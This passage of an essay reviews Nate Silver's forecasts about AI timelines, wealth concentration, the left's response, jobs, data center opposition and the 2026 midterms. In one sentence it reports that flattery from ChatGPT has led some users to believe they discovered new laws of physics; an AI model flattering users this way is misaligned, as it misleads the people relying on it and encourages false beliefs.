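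Cowen's window ends in July 2027, while Silver's starts in 2035. AI could still match the best humans and then stop improving. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, quoted by Astral Codex Ten, predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at geopolitical forecasting, because much of what happens is random and people are already near the limit of what can be predicted. But even if they are right, Silver was predicting when AI would match the best humans, and his dates were far too late.

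### The timelines shorten again

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, moved its forecasts in the opposite direction from Silver's in 2026. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened them slightly in August. On 10 November the AI Futures Project (2026) published another update, subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The "After All" suggests that the group had also moved away from 2027 for a time, so Silver wasn't alone in having second thoughts. Both updates are forecasts, so they don't yet prove that he was wrong to discount a very fast takeoff.

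His doubt that AI could reliably get beyond its training data has held up less well. He had made an exception for pure mathematics, where he thought logic could take a model further, and AI has since settled open problems there. By August 2026 he was also seeing a "spark" of independent problem-solving from AI in his own statistical work, which his exception didn't cover.

His expectation that AI would be uneven has held up much better. Silver claimed in December 2025 that this view had increasingly become the conventional wisdom during the year, and later progress has been uneven even where it has been fastest. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a researcher raised the estimated odds of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15 percent to just under 30, partly because of a leap in software engineering (the "SWE" of the title).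 The post predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will succeed half the time at programming jobs that would take a person years or even decades, if the results are easy to check and the work doesn't need many new ideas.

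## What does he expect AI to do to jobs, wealth and politics?

Silver has gone back and forth on how fast AI will improve, but he has been fairly consistent about who stands to gain. In "It's time to come to grips with AI", he argued in January 2025 that AI will redistribute wealth, power and agency, and that the companies at its frontier were already powerful. He told Jasmine Sun in August 2026 that this departs from Silicon Valley's usual story, in which a new technology gives small companies a chance against giants too big to move quickly. Some of the Valley's most powerful people and companies founded OpenAI, he said, and Google was already a giant. Anthropic impressed him by keeping up without those origins, but it too started with a lot of seed capital. Silver doubted that anyone in the industry would claim AI leads to more equality. He thought most would concede that it will create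 hugely powerful incumbents, with some form of universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody, to redistribute the money later.

Silver worries about a concentration of wealth that started long before chatbots. In the ChinaTalk interview, he said that the 10 or 100 richest people in the world, whoever they are at a given time, roughly double their wealth every decade after inflation. At that rate, about 7 percent a year, their wealth would grow eightfold in thirty years, while an economy growing by 3 percent a year would be about 2.4 times as large. Silver didn't attribute the doubling to AI. He concluded that if it continues, the course of history may depend more on what a few individuals happen to want.

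Agency, meaning people's ability to make choices that shape their lives, is harder to measure. Silver calls a future in which most people have less of it "Hyper-Commodified Casino Capitalism". In this scenario, daily life comes to resemble a casino that tracks its customers and adjusts the games in its own favor, though AI doesn't wipe anybody out. People who are good at judging risk may do well, but most people won't.

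People can also give up their agency to AI. Silver told ChinaTalk that some users treat chatbots as oracles, and that flattery from ChatGPT has encouraged people to think they have discovered a new law of physics. He expected politics and international relations to resist AI longer than most fields because conditions there keep changing, and he warned that a bad model is sometimes worse than no model. He said that today's AI might be better than a lot of elected officials, but mostly to criticize the officials.

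### The argument with the left

Inequality and corporate power are traditional concerns of the left, so its lack of interest in AI exasperated Silver. In the January post he called the left, as distinct from the "technocratic center", "totally out to lunch" on the issue. He cited dismissive tweets by the journalists Ken Klippenstein and Noah Kulwin, and the near silence of leading politicians. By his count, Bernie Sanders had tweeted about AI once in passing, and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had tweeted once about deepfakes.

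Silver argued that the left gives up its say over AI by calling it overhyped, because people who expect a technology to collapse have little reason to fight over who owns it. He suggested a stronger criticism, that AI may be bad because it works. If chatbots can do office work, they may shift income from employees to the owners of AI companies.

Max Read, who writes a newsletter about technology and politics, replied in early 2025 that Silver seemed to be answering two tweets when he could have chosen from many rigorous critics of AI. The objection is fair, because two tweets and a count of two politicians' posts are weak evidence of what a political movement thinks. But Read shared Silver's annoyance at smug dismissals of AI, and he thought it had become much harder to call the tools useless when so many people were using them for code and research.

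Read mainly objected to talk of AGI. He thought the term presents a long process, which existing institutions can shape, as a single deadline that everybody waits for. If he is right, the left can fight over AI as it would over any other industry, without first accepting Silicon Valley's forecasts. Silver's argument about power doesn't require AGI either, so this objection doesn't refute it.

Dan Kagan-Kans made the charge again in early 2026, with better evidence, in Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*. He quoted The Nation, The New Republic, The New York Review of Books and n+1, all of which had described language models as machines that predict or rearrange text without understanding it. He also found it odd that writers on the left expect bosses to replace workers with AI while insisting that AI can't do the work. But both can be true, because a company can save money by replacing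 people with something worse. Cory Doctorow, one of the writers he criticized, says roughly this is happening. That harm differs from the one Silver had in mind, where the replacement is good enough that the employer never wants the workers back.

The best answer to this line of criticism came from Brian Merchant, who was replying to Kagan-Kans, not Silver. In *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*, he pointed to polls in which Americans are more concerned than enthusiastic about AI, successful local campaigns against data centers, and majority support for regulation in states such as New York and California. He also cited the 2023 strikes, in which actors and screenwriters demanded protection against executives using AI to undermine their jobs.

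The strikes are the strongest of these as evidence against Silver. They took place more than a year before his post, and the strikers treated AI as a real threat to their work, which he said the left was failing to do. The polls are weaker evidence, because people can worry about AI without having taken the idea from the left. Merchant himself attributed some of the worry to AI executives, who keep telling the public that they intend to automate people's jobs.

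Others on the left disagreed among themselves. The title of Aftermath's *The Left Doesn't Hate Technology, We Hate Being Exploited* sums up one common reply. Bracy, in *The Critics are Right*, mostly took the critics' side against her own colleagues. She wrote that anyone working on AI policy on the left has to admit how widespread the dismissive view is. But she thought that whether AI is a world-shaking technology doesn't really matter, and that both camps were wrong to make so much of it.

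### "The singularity won't be gentle"

In January 2025, Silver treated mass job displacement as a medium-sized risk. A year later, he returned to the politics of disruption in "The singularity won't be gentle", a reply to "The Gentle Singularity", an essay by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman claims that people will adapt. Silver rejects this as a guide to what will happen politically, and history partly supports him. People did eventually adapt to the Industrial Revolution, but we can infer little from that about how the first generation to lose its trades behaved.

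Silver gave three reasons to expect a larger political reaction than the industry does:

- Silicon Valley is bad at politics.
- The left will wake up to AI late.
- AI threatens the creative classes, the writers, artists and other professionals who have an outsized influence on public opinion.

Silver heard a pitch on reporting trips for his book that combined the "90-10 gamble" with a promise that AI would take everybody's white-collar jobs, as if that were good news. He expected trouble once a wider audience heard it. He thinks AI companies have an actual problem, even when people who work there call it a marketing problem.

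The third reason is about influence more than numbers. If AI displaced equal numbers of screenwriters and warehouse workers, the public would probably hear more from the screenwriters. But the creative classes may not all react the same way. Sun cited 81,000 interviews published by Anthropic and said self-employed people were far more positive about AI because they choose which tasks to hand over. An employee whose boss expects more output has a different experience. Silver is one of those who can choose. He told Sun that AI can do work he would otherwise have to hire for, such as copy editing and fact checking, though he had advertised for a part-time editor at the end of 2025, according to his year-end review.

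He also suspects that AI will widen gaps between workers. He told ChinaTalk that AI seems to make the best people even more productive and may make less capable people worse, because they are tempted to use it in place of knowledge and experience.

Silver doesn't estimate how many jobs AI will eliminate or when, so nobody can check his accuracy on this. The labor data of late 2026 doesn't yet show mass displacement. US unemployment was 4.0 percent in November, although hiring had stalled, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That count depends on the reasons companies give, and it leaves out people they never hired. Goldman also estimated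 that construction work tied to data centers was 319,000 jobs above trend. AI is creating a lot of work for electricians for now, while Goldman sees it hurting employment in marketing and graphic design.

### Data centers

Those construction jobs have not made data centers popular. In August 2026 Silver noted that about 70 percent of Americans opposed building them in their own communities, and that Google searches for "data center" were almost ten times their 2024 level. Gallup had found the same level of opposition in May, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026).

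The 70 percent figure measures opposition to a data center nearby. It doesn't measure how strongly people feel or what they think of AI. Somebody can use ChatGPT every day and still not want a 700-acre data center down the road. A reader from northeastern Pennsylvania commented that people there had already had enough of warehouses, which look much the same and came with the same promises of jobs and tax revenue.

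Silver was cautious about such numbers. He thought issue polls deserved more skepticism than election polls, because they can't be checked against a result and their answers depend more on how the question is worded. He recognized that election polls can also be wrong, as when Francesca Hong led by 22 points in Wisconsin's primary for governor and lost by one. When an issue is still new, he said, people with no strong view will give an answer that sounds smart, a bit like a language model. He concluded that opinion of AI was only weakly negative and still forming.

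Sun based her account of the opposition on what residents told her during about ten days in Wisconsin and Michigan. She had expected anger about AI and jobs, but mostly heard anger at local officials who had signed confidentiality agreements with developers and, in the residents' view, sold them out. In Saline, Michigan, a township of fewer than 3,000 people, the board voted 4–1 against a data center but gave way after the developer sued. Sun thought worries about water were largely overblown, and estimated that one site would use about as much as the golf course next door. She took the strain on the power grid more seriously. She said a project might need anywhere from 500 to several thousand construction workers, but perhaps only 50 people to run the finished building.

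Silver thought people often express reasonable anxieties in arguably irrational ways. A resident may be wrong about the water but right to ask who benefits from a deal that nobody was allowed to discuss. He found the promised benefits too abstract, and he didn't want the industry's workless utopia even if it arrived. He said most people don't care that AI can solve very hard math problems. The most persuasive pitch he had heard came from someone in the industry, whom he didn't name, who presented AI as part of a patriotic revival of American manufacturing, with new power plants and robotics.

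### The test of November 2026

Silver predicted that 2024 was probably the last election in which AI was not a major line of conflict. The November 2026 midterms were the first national test, and the evidence conflicts. Voters sided against data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot contests, according to Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites exit polls in which a majority called data centers a top issue. But Mills also reported a post-election poll by Cygnal, a Republican firm, in which AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1 percent.

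These results can be reconciled because a voter can call several issues important while naming only one as the main reason for a vote, and very few would name AI ahead of the cost of living. When asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents to the Cygnal poll also put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies.

Candidates acted as if the issue mattered. According to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026), Democrats who took a hard line on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews unseated a Republican senator who had received $4.5 million from AI interests and whom her ads called "Data Center Darline". Money didn't help much elsewhere either. White (2026) found in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that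 the side backed by crypto and AI groups had lost nine of the twelve competitive races decided by the morning after the election.

Newsweek rated every member of Congress on AI policy and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it published were AI "boosters". That figure means little without knowing how many of the Republicans who kept their seats were also boosters, and Republicans were losing all over the country. Newsweek's other finding is more useful for judging Silver's prediction. The two parties' lawmakers had similar average scores on AI safety, jobs, regulation and national security and were far apart only on data centers, so AI did become a source of conflict between the parties, but a narrow one.

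This is closer to what Sun had predicted in August. She thought data centers would intensify existing concerns about electricity bills and corruption, but not decide national races by themselves. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told Newsweek's panel that voters weren't angry about any one thing AI was doing, but felt that the world was "spinning faster" and slipping out of their control. That also fits Silver's worry about agency.

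Silver also expected the left to turn, and there the result is clearer, at least among politicians. Sanders, whom he had faulted for a single passing tweet, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Sanders was already warning about AI when Transformer published its criticism early that year, so the turn was partly under way by the time "The singularity won't be gentle" appeared. Sun found another example in Abdul El-Sayed, a progressive Senate candidate in Michigan, who had a 22-point plan for regulating AI and, to her surprise, worried about existential risk.

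A ban on superintelligence makes sense only to people who think AI might really work, so Sanders has accepted the premise that Silver wanted the left to accept. The campaigns against data centers are weaker evidence that the left has accepted it, because a voter can oppose a data center over its effect on electricity bills and still believe that AI is a bubble.
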